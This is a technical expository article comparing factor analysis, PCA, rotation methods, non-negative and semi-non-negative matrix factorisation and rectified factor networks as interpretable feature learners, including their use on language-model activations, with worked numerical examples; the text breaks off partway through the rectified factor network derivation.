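# Sparse and non-negative factor models as interpretable feature learners, compared with sparse autoencoders

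## Background: describing data as a sum of learned patterns

A factor model represents each data point as a weighted sum of a fixed set of patterns, plus some error. An algorithm learns both the patterns and the weights from a large table of unlabelled numbers. Psychologists built the first such models in the early twentieth century to analyse test scores. Charles Spearman wanted to measure a single "general intelligence" behind pupils' correlated results, and Louis Leon Thurstone later allowed several factors. Since about 2023, researchers have applied a close relative, the sparse autoencoder, to the numbers that language models compute internally, hoping to identify what those models represent.

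### The factor model

Word counts in newspaper articles make a convenient example. Fix a vocabulary of d words and turn each article into a vector x, a list of d numbers giving how often each word occurs. The model is

x = Wh + e

W is a table with d rows and k columns. Each column is one pattern, with a weight for every word in the vocabulary. The list h contains k numbers, one for the amount of each pattern in this article, and e is the difference between the article's data and the sum of its patterns. All articles share the same W, but each has its own h and e.

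Suppose the vocabulary is just "goal", "match", "vote" and "budget", and W has a sport column (2, 3, 0, 0) and a politics column (0, 0, 1, 2). An article about public money for a stadium has counts (4, 7, 3, 5). With h = (2, 3), the model gives 2 × (2, 3, 0, 0) + 3 × (0, 0, 1, 2) = (4, 6, 3, 6), which leaves an error of (0, 1, 0, −1).

W is the dictionary and h is the code. One column of W, together with its weights across all the articles, is a unit. A feature is a property of the data itself, such as being about sport. Algorithms produce units, and we need further evidence to show that a unit matches a feature.

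If the articles are the columns of a matrix X, the equation becomes X ≈ WH, which approximately factorises X into two matrices. Hoyer points out in *Non-negative matrix factorization with sparseness constraints* that several well-known methods perform this same factorisation and differ only in their constraints and in what they minimise. W and H are never unique, because one can double a column of W and halve its weights, or reorder the columns along with their weights, without changing the fit. This is harmless because the patterns stay the same too.

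### Principal component analysis and factor analysis

Principal component analysis (PCA), which goes back to Karl Pearson and Harold Hotelling, builds the dictionary one column at a time. The first column is the direction along which the data vary most. The second has the largest variance among directions uncorrelated with the first, and so on. Jolliffe and Cadima (2016), in *Principal component analysis*, explain that the first k columns give the best k-dimensional approximation in squared error. They apply PCA to nine measurements of 88 fossil teeth. The first component's weights all have the same sign, so it measures overall size, and it accounts for 78.8% of the variance. The second contrasts three lengths with six heights and widths, so it measures a kind of shape, and it adds 16.7%. Components are often harder to name than these. Greenacre, Groenen and colleagues (2023), in a separate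 review also titled *Principal component analysis*, analyse five social indicators for 149 countries. Their second component is 0.80 × generosity + 0.26 × freedom of choice − 0.41 × perceived corruption − 0.27 × social support − 0.24 × life expectancy. They interpret it as mainly generosity against corruption, leaving out the three smaller terms.

Factor analysis turns the same equation into a probability model. *From Directions to Regions* (Shafran, Ronen and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard version before applying it to language models. In this version, the entries of h are independent draws from a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) with mean 0 and variance 1, and each entry of e is independent Gaussian noise with its own variance. The covariance of the data, meaning the table of how strongly each pair of variables moves together, is then WWᵀ + Ψ, where Ψ is a diagonal matrix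 of the noise variances. The patterns therefore have to account only for what the variables share. If the word "Tuesday" comes and goes for reasons unrelated to any other word, factor analysis can treat that variation as noise, whereas PCA has no separate term for it.

### Rotation: many dictionaries, one fit

The simplest case has two topics and no error. Each article is a point whose horizontal coordinate is the amount of sport in it and whose vertical coordinate is the amount of politics. Suppose there are four articles, two purely about sport and two purely about politics, so all four lie on the axes. The natural dictionary has the columns (1, 0) and (0, 1), and every code has a single nonzero entry.

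Rotating the dictionary by 45 degrees gives the new columns (0.71, 0.71), which is sport plus politics, and (−0.71, 0.71), which is politics minus sport.

| Article | Code with the original dictionary | Code with the rotated dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | (3, 0) | (2.12, −2.12) |
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0.71, −0.71) |
| (0, 3) | (0, 3) | (2.12, 2.12) |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0.71, 0.71) |

Both dictionaries rebuild all four articles perfectly. For the first article, 2.12 × (0.71, 0.71) − 2.12 × (−0.71, 0.71) gives (3, 0), up to rounding. But someone who reads the rotated units one at a time will conclude that a pure sport article contains 2.12 units of "sport plus politics" and −2.12 units of "politics minus sport".

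The same thing happens in any number of dimensions. If Q is a rotation matrix, then QQᵀ is the identity, so (WQ)(Qᵀh) = Wh. The covariance does not change either, because (WQ)(WQ)ᵀ = WWᵀ. Factor analysis can therefore find the plane (or higher-dimensional subspace) that the columns of W span, but the data do not determine which set of axes to use within it.

PCA returns a definite set of axes because it orders them by variance, but that doesn't help here, since the axes are exactly those of the rotated dictionary. PCA normally subtracts the mean first, and the direction of greatest variance for these four articles is then the diagonal from sport to politics, which accounts for 83% of the total variance.

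For most of a century, statisticians criticized factor analysis because, under the Gaussian model, every rotation of the factors fits the data equally well. Anderson and Rubin showed this in 1956, and Rohe and Zeng (2020) trace the dispute in *Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference*. The usual conclusion was that the factors could not be interpreted, or as the statistician Cosma Shalizi later asked, "how on Earth can we interpret them?" Practitioners kept rotating their factors anyway, because rotation often made them easier to read.

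### Constraints that remove the freedom

If we plot the four articles, the points lie along two lines that show which axes are right, whereas a round Gaussian cloud has no such lines. To use this structure, a method needs a rule in addition to fitting the data well, and three rules matter most.

Non-negativity, the constraint behind non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), forbids negative numbers in the codes and, in some methods, in the dictionary too. It rules out the 45-degree rotation, because the sport articles would then need entries of −2.12 and −0.71. How far the constraint narrows the possible solutions depends on the data. If every article mixed a lot of sport with a lot of politics, other pairs of non-negative patterns would fit just as well.

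A sparsity rule favours solutions with many zeros, so it picks the original codes, which have one nonzero entry each, over the rotated codes, which have two. Thurstone proposed such a rule in the 1930s under the name "simple structure", and wrote that it met "a storm of protest from the statisticians". He rotated the factors by hand and by eye. Henry Kaiser's 1958 Varimax method uses a formula to pick the rotation whose entries are the most unequal in size. In the example, this amounts to maximising the sum of the entries' fourth powers, which is 3⁴ + 1⁴ + 3⁴ + 1⁴ = 164 for the original codes and 82 for the rotated ones.

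Independence means that the amount of one pattern in an article does not help predict the amount of another. Independence alone is not enough to identify the patterns, because independent Gaussian weights of equal variance stay independent under every rotation. A theorem by James Clerk Maxwell, central to Rohe and Zeng's argument, shows that only the Gaussian distribution has this property. If the weights are independent and not Gaussian, the data determine the axes up to order and sign. Independent component analysis (ICA) finds these axes by computing the directions along which the data are least Gaussian.

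Sparsity can help recover independent factors. Rohe and Zeng prove that any variable that is exactly zero more than five-sixths of the time, but not always, has heavier tails than a Gaussian, as measured by its fourth moment. If the factors are independent, Varimax needs these heavy tails to recover the true axes. They tried Varimax on a table recording which of 102,660 words occurred in each of 300,000 *New York Times* articles. Plots of one principal component against another showed streaks of points running out from the centre at an angle to the axes, and after a Varimax rotation the streaks lay along the axes. The proof assumes independent factors, but news topics such as elections and budgets tend to appear together, so the plots are encouraging evidence but don't guarantee that Varimax found the true axes.

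Fixing the rotation determines the dictionary W but leaves the codes h partly uncertain. Peeters (2026), in *Perspectives on Latent Factor Indeterminacy and its Implications for Data Representation*, revisits this old problem by counting unknowns. Each data point supplies d numbers, but the factor analysis model has k factors and d separate noise terms, so many values of h fit the same observation even when W is known exactly. Peeters shows that this uncertainty vanishes as the number of observed variables grows without limit. It is therefore a serious problem for a twenty-question survey but a smaller one for data with thousands of dimensions.

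### Sparse codes and sparse dictionaries

Either half of the factorisation can be sparse. In a sparse code, each article uses few patterns, while in a sparse dictionary, each pattern involves few words. Thurstone's rule applied to the dictionary, as his tables listed which psychological tests depended on which factors. *Sparse estimation via nonconcave penalized likelihood in a factor analysis model* (2012) describes the extreme case, a "perfect simple structure" in which each observed variable has a nonzero weight in at most one column. The zeros counted in the four-article example were in the codes.

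Whether the codes or the dictionary should be sparse depends on the subject. Hoyer gives the example of a doctor with a table of patients and symptoms. Most diseases are rare, so each patient's code should be sparse, but one disease can cause many symptoms, so the dictionary should not be. For a collection of images, it can make sense to want both to be sparse, because a given object appears in few pictures and covers a small part of each. The two constraints are mathematically symmetric, since transposing the data table swaps the roles of W and H, but they have quite different interpretations. Methods with similar names do not all impose the same one.

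### Activations in a language model

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a vector of numbers, called activations, for each token at each layer. Collecting the vectors from one layer over a large body of text gives a data table like the one for newspaper articles, with tokens in context in place of articles and vector coordinates in place of words.

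Most current language models are transformers, which keep a running vector r for each token, called the residual stream. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) describes this stream as a shared channel. Each layer first adds the output of its attention component, which brings in information from other tokens, and then the output of a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which works on each token separately. At any depth, r is therefore the initial vector plus everything the layers have added so far.

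An MLP layer first computes a = σ(Kr), where K is a matrix of trained weights and σ is a simple nonlinear function applied to each entry separately. A common choice is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The entries of a are the activations of the layer's neurons, and a usually has several times as many entries as r. The layer then adds Va to the residual stream, where V is another matrix of trained weights. Va is a sum in which neuron j contributes its activation times a fixed vector, the j-th column of V.

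This already has the form of a factor model, with V as the dictionary and a as the code. But many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond strongly to several things with no evident connection, so we can't interpret the code by giving each neuron a single meaning. In the residual stream, the coordinates themselves are arbitrary. Apart from some details of normalisation, we could rotate the whole stream, adjust the weights that read from it and write to it, and get the same computation. We can't rotate MLP neurons this way because σ acts on each one individually.

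Researchers therefore fit a new dictionary to the activations, and must again choose whether to make the dictionary or the code sparse. Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, factorise the neuron activations a with semi-NMF, which requires non-negative codes but allows dictionary entries of either sign. They keep only the largest entries in each dictionary column, up to a fixed percentage, so that each unit is a small group of neurons. Sparse autoencoders instead make the code sparse, so that few units may be active on any one token, though each unit may involve every coordinate.

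### Superposition

Rotating feature directions is enough to make neurons polysemantic. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, take two features that lie along the axes of two neurons and rotate them by 45 degrees, as with the sport and politics articles. Each neuron then responds to both features, but the two directions remain at right angles, and rotating them back recovers both features completely.

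The superposition hypothesis is the stronger claim that networks represent more features than they have dimensions, as overlapping directions, and that this works because the features are rarely present together. Shi and colleagues work out the smallest case, in which two features share a single number. The first feature adds 1 to the number and the second subtracts 1. Reading a positive value as the first feature and a negative value as the second fails only when both are present and cancel out. If each occurs independently 1% of the time, this happens once in 10,000 cases, and the rule recovers about 99% of each feature's variance. The best linear readout recovers half, however rare the features are. With three features as directions 120 degrees apart in a plane, a similar rule recovers any feature that occurs alone, but if all three occur at equal strength, they sum to zero and can't be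 distinguished from no features at all.

If the superposition hypothesis is right, the dictionaries learned by classical methods have too few columns. PCA can return at most d components, and factor analysis normally assumes far fewer factors than variables. Describing a network in superposition requires an overcomplete dictionary, with k larger than d. If the columns of such a dictionary span the space, infinitely many codes reproduce any given x exactly, even when W is known. Sparsity then has a second purpose, because preferring codes with more zeros is one way to choose among them.

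Toy networks trained on artificial features show superposition, but Barez and colleagues still call it a hypothesis for large language models in their November 2026 survey. Polysemantic neurons do not prove it, since they can also arise in networks with at least as many neurons as features. Finding readable units with dictionary methods does not prove it either, because these methods can find such units without any superposition. A prior assumption is the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activations and that activations are roughly sums of such directions. Without something like it, there would be no reason to expect x = Wh + e to describe a network. Barez and colleagues judge it a useful approximation with known exceptions.

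The experimenter chooses the features in a toy network and can check whether a method finds them, but nobody has a list of the features in a trained language model. The question is therefore which method can find the features that the network uses, given only a table of activations. Shi and colleagues distinguish several claims that are easy to confuse: that some decoder can read a feature's value from the activations, that a method has recovered the feature's actual direction, and that changing the activations along that direction changes the network's behaviour in the expected way. A small reconstruction error does not establish any of these claims, since both dictionaries for the four articles had an error of zero.

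## The case for non-negativity: data as a sum of parts

Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) requires every entry of W and H to be non-negative. The data must then be non-negative too, as word counts and pixel brightnesses are. Pentti Paatero and Unto Tapper published a version of the method in 1994. Daniel Lee and Sebastian Seung made it famous in 1999 by arguing that people usually think of a whole as its parts added together, so a method that can only add should find parts. The strongest form of this argument is that non-negativity alone makes units interpretable, without a separate constraint for sparsity or independence.

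### Three pictures of three pixels

Let X be the matrix with rows (2, 0, 2), (2, 0, 2) and (0, 3, 3). Its columns are three tiny pictures, (2, 2, 0), (0, 0, 3) and (2, 2, 3), and the third is the sum of the other two.

With two units, NMF gives the dictionary columns (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). PCA first subtracts the average picture, (1.33, 1.33, 2), then returns the directions (0.47, 0.47, −0.75) and (0.53, 0.53, 0.66).

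| Picture | NMF code | PCA code |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 2, 0) | (2, 0) | (2.12, −0.62) |
| (0, 0, 3) | (0, 3) | (−2.00, −0.74) |
| (2, 2, 3) | (2, 3) | (−0.12, 1.37) |

Both methods rebuild the pictures exactly. The NMF codes list which parts each picture contains. PCA's directions amount to "top part minus bottom part" and "both parts", and its codes are hard to read even in this small example. The first picture's third pixel is zero, and PCA produces that value by cancellation. It starts with the average of 2, then subtracts 1.59 for the first direction and 0.41 for the second.

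A non-negative model cannot subtract, so its units cannot cancel each other. If the fit is exact, each data point is a sum of the active units' weighted patterns, and none of these can exceed the data point in any coordinate. A reader who sees a "mouth" unit active on a face can therefore look for the mouth in the photograph, whereas in PCA another unit might have cancelled it.

The other fact is that data with many zeros force zeros into W and H, even without an explicit sparsity constraint. If a pixel is black in a picture, every unit active on that picture must also be black at that pixel. Real fits are only approximate, so both facts hold less strictly as the error grows.

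### The multiplicative updates

Lee and Seung (2001), in *Algorithms for Non-negative Matrix Factorization*, give two measures of misfit that one can minimise. One is the squared error, the sum of (X − WH)² over all entries. The other is a divergence,

D = Σ [X log(X / WH) − X + WH],

where the sum again runs over entries and each symbol stands for a single entry. It is zero only when the fit is perfect. Lesens, Cohen and Uçar (2026), in *An Efficient Newton Algorithm for Nonnegative Matrix Factorization with the Kullback-Leibler Divergence*, explain the choice between them in terms of noise. Squared error corresponds to Gaussian noise, and the divergence to the Poisson noise of counting processes, such as word counts.

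For squared error, the two update rules are

H ← H × (WᵀX) / (WᵀWH)

W ← W × (XHᵀ) / (WHHᵀ)

Here × and / work entry by entry, while WᵀX and the other terms in brackets are ordinary matrix products. For the divergence, with i numbering the coordinates, a the units and j the data points, the rules are

H_aj ← H_aj × [Σ_i W_ia X_ij / (WH)_ij] / Σ_i W_ia

W_ia ← W_ia × [Σ_j H_aj X_ij / (WH)_ij] / Σ_j H_aj

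The algorithm starts from random positive numbers and alternates between updating H and W until the error stops falling. Each update multiplies the weights by ratios that compare the data with the current reconstruction WH. Where the reconstruction is too small, the ratio exceeds 1 and the weights that contribute to that region grow. When the fit is perfect, every ratio is 1 and the weights stay the same. The ratios contain only sums and products of non-negative numbers, so no weight can turn negative.

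A small example shows why many weights end at zero. Suppose the units are fixed at (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1), and the data point is (2, 1, 0). Ordinary least squares gives the code (1.67, −0.33). It uses a lot of the first unit, which makes the middle coordinate too large, and subtracts some of the second to compensate. When the squared-error update starts from (1, 1), the second weight goes from 1 to 0.33, 0.20, 0.12 and 0.07, and eventually each step multiplies it by about two-thirds. The code approaches (1.5, 0), the best code without negative numbers. Weights that an unconstrained fit would make negative usually end at zero in this way.

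The multiplication also keeps a weight at zero once it is exactly zero, even if the dictionary later changes so that a positive weight would fit better. Pav (2024), in *An Iterative Algorithm for Regularized Non-negative Matrix Factorizations*, recasts the update as an addition, which lets such a weight become positive again.

Lee and Seung's rule is a form of gradient descent. Ordinary gradient descent on the squared error would add η(WᵀX − WᵀWH) to H, with a small step size η. Giving each entry its own step size, H / (WᵀWH), turns this sum into the product above. Lee and Seung prove that the error never rises, even though these steps are not small. For the current code h, they construct a function G that equals the error F at h and is at least as large as F everywhere else. The update moves to the code h′ that minimizes G, so F(h′) ≤ G(h′) ≤ G(h) = F(h). G has no terms that mix different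 weights, so each weight has its own simple formula.

### Faces and encyclopedia articles

In 1999 Lee and Seung tried NMF on 2,429 photographs of faces, aligned by hand and reduced to 19 × 19 pixels. With 49 units, NMF learned small patches that resembled mouths, noses and other facial parts in different positions and shapes. It represented each face with only some of these patches. PCA learned "eigenfaces", which cover the whole face with positive and negative regions. Many of them have no obvious meaning. Vector quantisation, which describes each face with a single unit, learned complete prototype faces.

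They also reported that ICA gives units that cover the whole face when it makes the codes independent. They attributed this to the independence assumption, since the parts of a face tend to occur together. NMF assumes nothing about which parts occur together, which is an advantage over the independence-based methods.

The text data were word counts for 30,991 encyclopedia articles, with a vocabulary of 15,276 words, and NMF was fitted with 200 units. One unit gave high weights to "supreme", "court" and "justice", another to "president", "congress" and "elected", and NMF combined both to represent the article on the United States Constitution. The word "lead" was prominent in two units, once alongside "copper" and "steel" and once alongside "rules" and "law", so NMF had separated two meanings of the word using only the words that occurred with it.

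These results are striking, but Lee and Seung judged them by eye. They printed all 49 face units but only a handful of the 200 text units, so it is hard to know how typical the good text units were. They did not expect NMF to find the parts of objects photographed from very different viewpoints, or of objects with many moving joints, and they did not claim that non-negativity is sufficient in general.

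### When the parts do not appear

Hoyer repeated the face experiment on the same photographs and again obtained parts. On a different collection, the ORL faces, NMF instead learned units that covered the whole face. Stan Li and colleagues had found the same thing in 2001 and attributed it mainly to the ORL photographs being less carefully aligned. If the mouth falls on different pixels in different photographs, no fixed set of pixels corresponds to the mouth, and there is no additive part for NMF to find. The original result therefore depended partly on how well the faces were aligned.

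NMF can also fail in a way that good alignment cannot fix. *Non-negative Sparse Coding* (Hoyer, 2002) shows this in a toy experiment with 3 × 3 pictures built from ten known features: the six horizontal and vertical bars, and the four double bars made of two neighbouring bars. With six units, NMF found the six single bars. With ten units, it failed to find the double bars and no longer recovered all the single ones. A double bar is the sum of two single bars, so six units already fit the data perfectly, and no particular use of the other four lowers the error further.

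Hoyer's remedy was to add a penalty on the total weight in the code. Non-negative sparse coding minimises

½‖X − WH‖² + λ Σ H

where ‖·‖² is the sum of squared entries, no number may be negative, and every column of W has length 1. Without the fixed length, one could make the penalty vanish by scaling W up and H down. The code update gains one term:

H ← H × (WᵀX) / (WᵀWH + λ)

The λ in the denominator pulls every weight towards zero. The dictionary no longer has such a simple update rule, so Hoyer takes a small gradient step, sets negative entries to zero and rescales the columns.

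With ten units, this method found all ten features because the penalty is lower when a double bar has its own unit. A single bar has three pixels, so in a column of length 1 each pixel has the value 1/√3. Drawing a double bar of brightness 1 from two single bars takes a weight of √3 on each, or 3.46 in total. A dedicated double-bar unit has six pixels of value 1/√6, so it needs a weight of only √6, or 2.45.

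That was the right answer here because Hoyer had put the double bars into the data. But for the same reason, a sparsity penalty would favour a merged unit whenever two separate features often occur together at similar strengths, so it can hide a real distinction as well as recover one.

In 2004 Hoyer replaced the penalty with direct control. For a vector x with n entries, he defines

sparseness(x) = (√n − Σ|xᵢ| / √Σxᵢ²) / (√n − 1)

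The result is 1 if only one entry is nonzero and 0 if all entries have the same size. The sport column from the Background section was (2, 3, 0, 0). Its entries sum to 5 and its length is √13 = 3.61, so its sparseness is (2 − 5/3.61) / (2 − 1) = 0.61. The measure does not count zeros, so a column without any can still score high. For example, (10, 1, 1, 1) scores 0.72 because most of its length comes from one entry.

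The user sets a target sparseness for the columns of W, the rows of H, or both. After each gradient step, the algorithm replaces each constrained vector with the nearest non-negative vector that has the required sparseness. A row of H contains one unit's weights across all the data, so constraining the rows of H makes each unit rarely active, though any particular data point may still use many units.

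The ORL faces separated into local parts when the dictionary columns were set to a sparseness of 0.5, 0.6 or 0.75, and the parts became more local at the higher settings. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because constraining images to be mostly dark tends to produce small patches. On the original faces, Hoyer also removed the parts, either by setting the dictionary's sparseness to 0.2 or by constraining the codes to a sparseness of 0.8 and leaving the dictionary unconstrained.

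His experiment with photographs of natural scenes is more convincing. He cut them into small patches, filtered them, and stored positive and negative contrast in separate channels so that no number was negative. Plain NMF learned round blobs. When he constrained the codes to a sparseness of 0.85 and left the dictionary's sparseness unconstrained, NMF learned oriented edges and lines, which resemble the features that the early visual system uses, even though the constraint did not specify edges. He required non-negativity in both runs, so the change came from the sparse codes.

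### Semi-NMF: data with negative entries

A sum of non-negative terms is never negative, so NMF cannot describe data of mixed sign, such as the residual stream of a language model. Adding a large enough constant to every entry would remove the negative values. Ding, Li and Jordan (2008), in *Convex and Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorizations*, tried this on two data sets with known classes. The accuracy with which the units recovered the classes fell on both, from 59.0% to 50.3% on one of them.

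They proposed semi-NMF instead, which requires only the codes to be non-negative. The idea comes from k-means clustering, which assigns each data point to one of k centres. K-means can be written as a factorisation in which the columns of W are the centres and each column of H contains a single 1 that marks the chosen centre. Semi-NMF allows any non-negative weights in H, so a point can belong to several clusters to different degrees.

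With H fixed, the best dictionary has a closed form, the ordinary least-squares solution:

W = XHᵀ(HHᵀ)⁻¹

The codes need a new rule, because WᵀX may now contain negative numbers, and multiplying by a negative ratio would flip the sign of a weight. Ding and colleagues split each matrix A into A⁺, which keeps the positive entries, and A⁻, which keeps the sizes of the negative ones, so that A = A⁺ − A⁻. The update is

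H ← H × √( [(WᵀX)⁺ + (WᵀW)⁻H] / [(WᵀX)⁻ + (WᵀW)⁺H] )

Each negative term moves to the other side of the fraction, where it counts as positive. If all the data and dictionary entries are non-negative, there are no negative terms, and the ratio is the square root of Lee and Seung's. Ding and colleagues prove that the error never rises under this update either. They start H from a k-means solution and add 0.2 to every entry, because any zeros would otherwise stay zero.

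### What a signed dictionary gives up

The argument that an active unit must fit inside the data fails for semi-NMF, because a negative entry in one unit can cancel a positive entry in another. This gives back a surprising amount of freedom. Gillis and Kumar (2014), in *Exact and Heuristic Algorithms for Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, prove that any factorisation with k units, whatever its signs, can be converted into a semi-NMF with k + 1 units and exactly the same fit.

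The construction adds one column to W, equal to minus the sum of the others. The k + 1 columns now add up to zero, so adding the same constant to every weight in a code leaves the reconstruction unchanged, and a large enough constant makes every weight non-negative.

We can try this on the rotated dictionary from the Background section, whose units were "sport plus politics", (0.71, 0.71), and "politics minus sport", (−0.71, 0.71). The pure sport article (3, 0) had the code (2.12, −2.12), which non-negativity ruled out. The extra column is (0, −1.41), or "minus politics". Adding 2.12 to each weight gives the code (4.24, 0, 2.12), which has no negative weights and describes the article as 4.24 of "sport plus politics" and 2.12 of "minus politics". With one more unit, non-negativity no longer rules out the unreadable dictionary.

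Sometimes even the extra unit is unnecessary. In a small example with two units, Ding and colleagues found an error of 0.27944 for semi-NMF and 0.27940 for the best unconstrained factorisation. They took this as good news because the constraint barely increased the error. For interpretability it is a warning, because a constraint that hardly changes the fit has ruled out few of the alternatives.

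Semi-NMF also loses most of the zeros. Across seven data sets, 82% to 99.9% of its code entries were nonzero, even after Ding and colleagues discarded tiny values. Convex-NMF, their stricter variant in which each dictionary column must be a weighted average of data points, reduced this to between 49% and 64%, but its error in the small example was higher, at 0.309.

Semi-NMF is still easier to interpret than PCA in one respect: each unit is either absent or present in some amount, so nobody has to interpret a negative amount of it. A direction and its opposite can also be separate units. But Lee and Seung's case for parts depended on both matrices being non-negative. When Shafran, Geiger and Geva apply semi-NMF to the neurons of a language model, the sparsity they impose on the dictionary has to replace much of the effect that the sign constraint has in ordinary NMF.

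### Cost and local optima

Each round of multiplicative updates uses the whole data table and takes a number of operations proportional to d × n × k, for d coordinates, n data points and k units. For the 1999 faces, this product is 361 × 2,429 × 49, or about 43 million. Encoding a new data point also requires solving a small optimisation problem, but with W fixed this problem is convex, so any local optimum is also a global one.

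The updates are easy to program but can be slow. For the divergence, Lesens and colleagues prove that Lee and Seung's function G is the tightest upper bound that treats each weight separately, so any tighter bound must account for how the weights interact. Their algorithm accounts for these interactions. Each round requires computation proportional to d × n × k², but makes enough progress that the algorithm is competitive with the fastest existing methods.

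Learning W and H together is harder. The error is convex in either matrix alone but not in both together, so different starting points can lead to different solutions. Finding the best NMF is NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm solves every case unless P = NP. Gillis and Kumar show that semi-NMF is NP-hard even with a single unit. For some data no best semi-NMF exists, because one can always get slightly closer to an error that no solution attains. They also point out that an error that never rises may still level off somewhere other than a local minimum, so the guarantee for Ding and colleagues' updates does not ensure that they reach one.

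In practice, slowness may be a bigger difficulty than bad local optima. In *An Exterior Method for Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, Lu, Monsoor and colleagues (2026) start with the best unconstrained factorisation, which standard linear algebra can compute. They then search through its rotations, all of which fit equally well, for one with as little negative weight as possible. If some rotation has no negative entries, it is the best possible NMF. On the four newspaper articles, this search would turn the 45-degree dictionary back to sport and politics. When negative entries remain, the algorithm removes them and then descends to a local minimum.

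Lu and colleagues compared their method with nine others, running each of the nine from different starting points. On three real data sets, their method reached the same error in 14% to 26% less time than its closest competitor. The other methods usually reached a similar error if run long enough, often for days. Only four of more than 400 comparisons led to distinct minima.

That is reassuring about the error but less so about the units. Lu and colleagues count two solutions as equivalent if one is a rescaled and rotated version of the other, and a rotation can change what every unit means. On the real data they also checked for a stricter match, in which the units are the same apart from order and scale. They found it at the minima, but the share of matching units dropped sharply when an algorithm stopped even slightly short of a minimum. Two runs with nearly the same error can therefore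 produce different units because one stopped early.

### Choosing the number of units

The user normally fixes the number of units, k, in advance (De Handschutter, Gillis and Siebert, 2020, *Deep Matrix Factorizations*). The fitting error is a poor guide to k, because adding a unit never makes the best achievable fit worse. Adding a sixth component in PCA leaves the first five unchanged, whereas adding a sixth unit in NMF can change all the others. The bars experiment illustrates the risk of choosing too many units.

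This problem is most severe with an overcomplete dictionary, which the superposition hypothesis calls for. Once k reaches d, NMF can fit the data perfectly but uselessly by setting W to the identity matrix and H to a copy of the data, which makes every coordinate its own unit. Semi-NMF can fit any data perfectly with at most d + 1 units. Beyond that point, reconstruction error can't be used to tell a meaningful dictionary from a meaningless one, and non-negativity alone doesn't help. Hoyer's penalty does help, because it is lower for some perfect fits than for others.

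## The case for rectified factor analysis: sparse codes inside a probability model

NMF and semi-NMF do not estimate how noisy each coordinate is, so with enough units they also fit the noise. Factor analysis does estimate it, but its codes are dense, have entries of both signs and depend on an arbitrary rotation. Clevert, Mayr and colleagues (2015) combined the two approaches in *Rectified Factor Networks*. Their rectified factor network (RFN) is a factor analysis whose codes must be non-negative. They wanted to use many units to find events that are both rare, occurring in few data points, and small, affecting few coordinates. An example is a side effect that only a few drugs have and that changes the activity of only a few genes.

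Rectified factor analysis keeps its codes non-negative because most possible events are absent from any given data point, and a code that recorded how absent each one is would mostly record random fluctuations. This reason differs from Lee and Seung's argument for non-negativity, which is about parts.

### Biclusters and FABIA

RFNs grew out of work on gene expression data, which is a table of how active each gene is in each sample of cells. Biologists search these tables for biclusters. A bicluster is a set of samples and a set of genes on which those samples behave alike, even if they differ on all other genes. A factor model represents a bicluster as a unit with nonzero weights for only a few samples and a few genes. For example, a unit with nonzero weights for 5 of 100 samples and 8 of 1,000 genes contributes to only 40 entries in the table. Biclusters can overlap, and a sample can belong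 to several or none.

*FABIA* (Hochreiter, Bodenhofer and colleagues, 2010) adapts factor analysis to biclustering. It replaces the Gaussian distribution of the factors with a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and heavier tails. Hochreiter and colleagues found that FABIA beat all 11 competing methods on 100 simulated data sets with planted biclusters.

Some of the same researchers later listed FABIA's weaknesses in *Rectified factor networks for biclustering of omics data* (Clevert, Unterthiner and colleagues, 2017). They reported that its computation grows with the cube of the number of units. This limits FABIA to about 20 units, which capture the large and common patterns. Several units may encode the same event. The codes are never exactly zero, so the user must choose a threshold to decide which samples belong to a bicluster. A unit can also have large positive codes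 for some samples and large negative codes for others, so it is unclear which of the two opposite patterns the unit represents.

### The posterior mean

Given W, the noise variances Ψ and a data point x, factor analysis does not return a single code. It returns a probability distribution over codes, the posterior, which combines the data with the prior assumption that each factor has mean 0 and variance 1. The posterior is Gaussian, with mean m and covariance Σ:

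m = (I + WᵀΨ⁻¹W)⁻¹ WᵀΨ⁻¹x

Σ = (I + WᵀΨ⁻¹W)⁻¹

Suppose one unit raises two genes equally, so its column is (1, 1), and the genes have noise variances of 1 and 4. If both genes are 3 above their averages, the posterior mean is (3/1 + 3/4) / (1 + 1/1 + 1/4) = 1.67. The noisier gene gets a quarter of the other's weight. Least squares would give 3, but the prior pulls the estimate towards zero.

This code takes little computation because the matrix that multiplies x is the same for every data point. It is also linear, so it is not sparse. If both genes are 3 below average, the posterior mean is −1.67, and it is zero only when the two genes' contributions cancel exactly.

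### Why a sparse or rectified prior is not enough

A prior that gives negative factors zero probability enforces non-negativity, but it never makes a posterior mean exactly zero, because the mean of a distribution over positive values is positive. In the two-gene example with both genes 3 below average, cutting off the negative part of the posterior moves its mean from −1.67 to 0.22. The code therefore still contains some of the unit, even though the data are strong evidence that it is absent.

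A prior can also place some probability exactly at zero. *Bayesian non-negative factor analysis for reconstructing transcription factor mediated regulatory networks* uses such a prior for transcription factors, proteins that control gene activity, so that the model can describe one as completely suppressed. But averaging over zero and positive values still gives a positive mean.

A prior that favours sparsity doesn't guarantee sparse codes, because the posterior also depends on the data. When Clevert and colleagues tried factor analysis with a Laplace prior, at most 6% of the code entries were close to zero. Non-Gaussian priors also make inference slow, since each new data point requires a numerical integral or an iterative approximation.

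One could instead report the most probable code, which would be exactly zero in the two-gene example. Hoyer's non-negative sparse coding in effect does this, but it must solve an optimisation problem for each data point.

### Posterior regularisation

RFNs leave the prior Gaussian and constrain the posterior instead. The technique, posterior regularisation, comes from Kuzman Ganchev and colleagues, who published it in 2010. It introduces a second distribution Q for each data point, which must satisfy the chosen constraints, and maximises

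F = average over the data of [log p(x) − KL(Q ‖ p(h | x))]

The first term is the log-likelihood, which measures how well the factor analysis model explains the data. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when Q equals the true posterior and grows as the two diverge. Without constraints, one could always set Q to the posterior, which gives ordinary factor analysis. With constraints, F is higher for a dictionary W whose posteriors are already close to satisfying them, so the constraints shape W as well as the codes.

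In an RFN, Q is a Gaussian, and its mean μ is the code. The best covariance for Q is the Σ given above, so only μ remains to be found. It should minimise the average of

(μ − m)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ − m)

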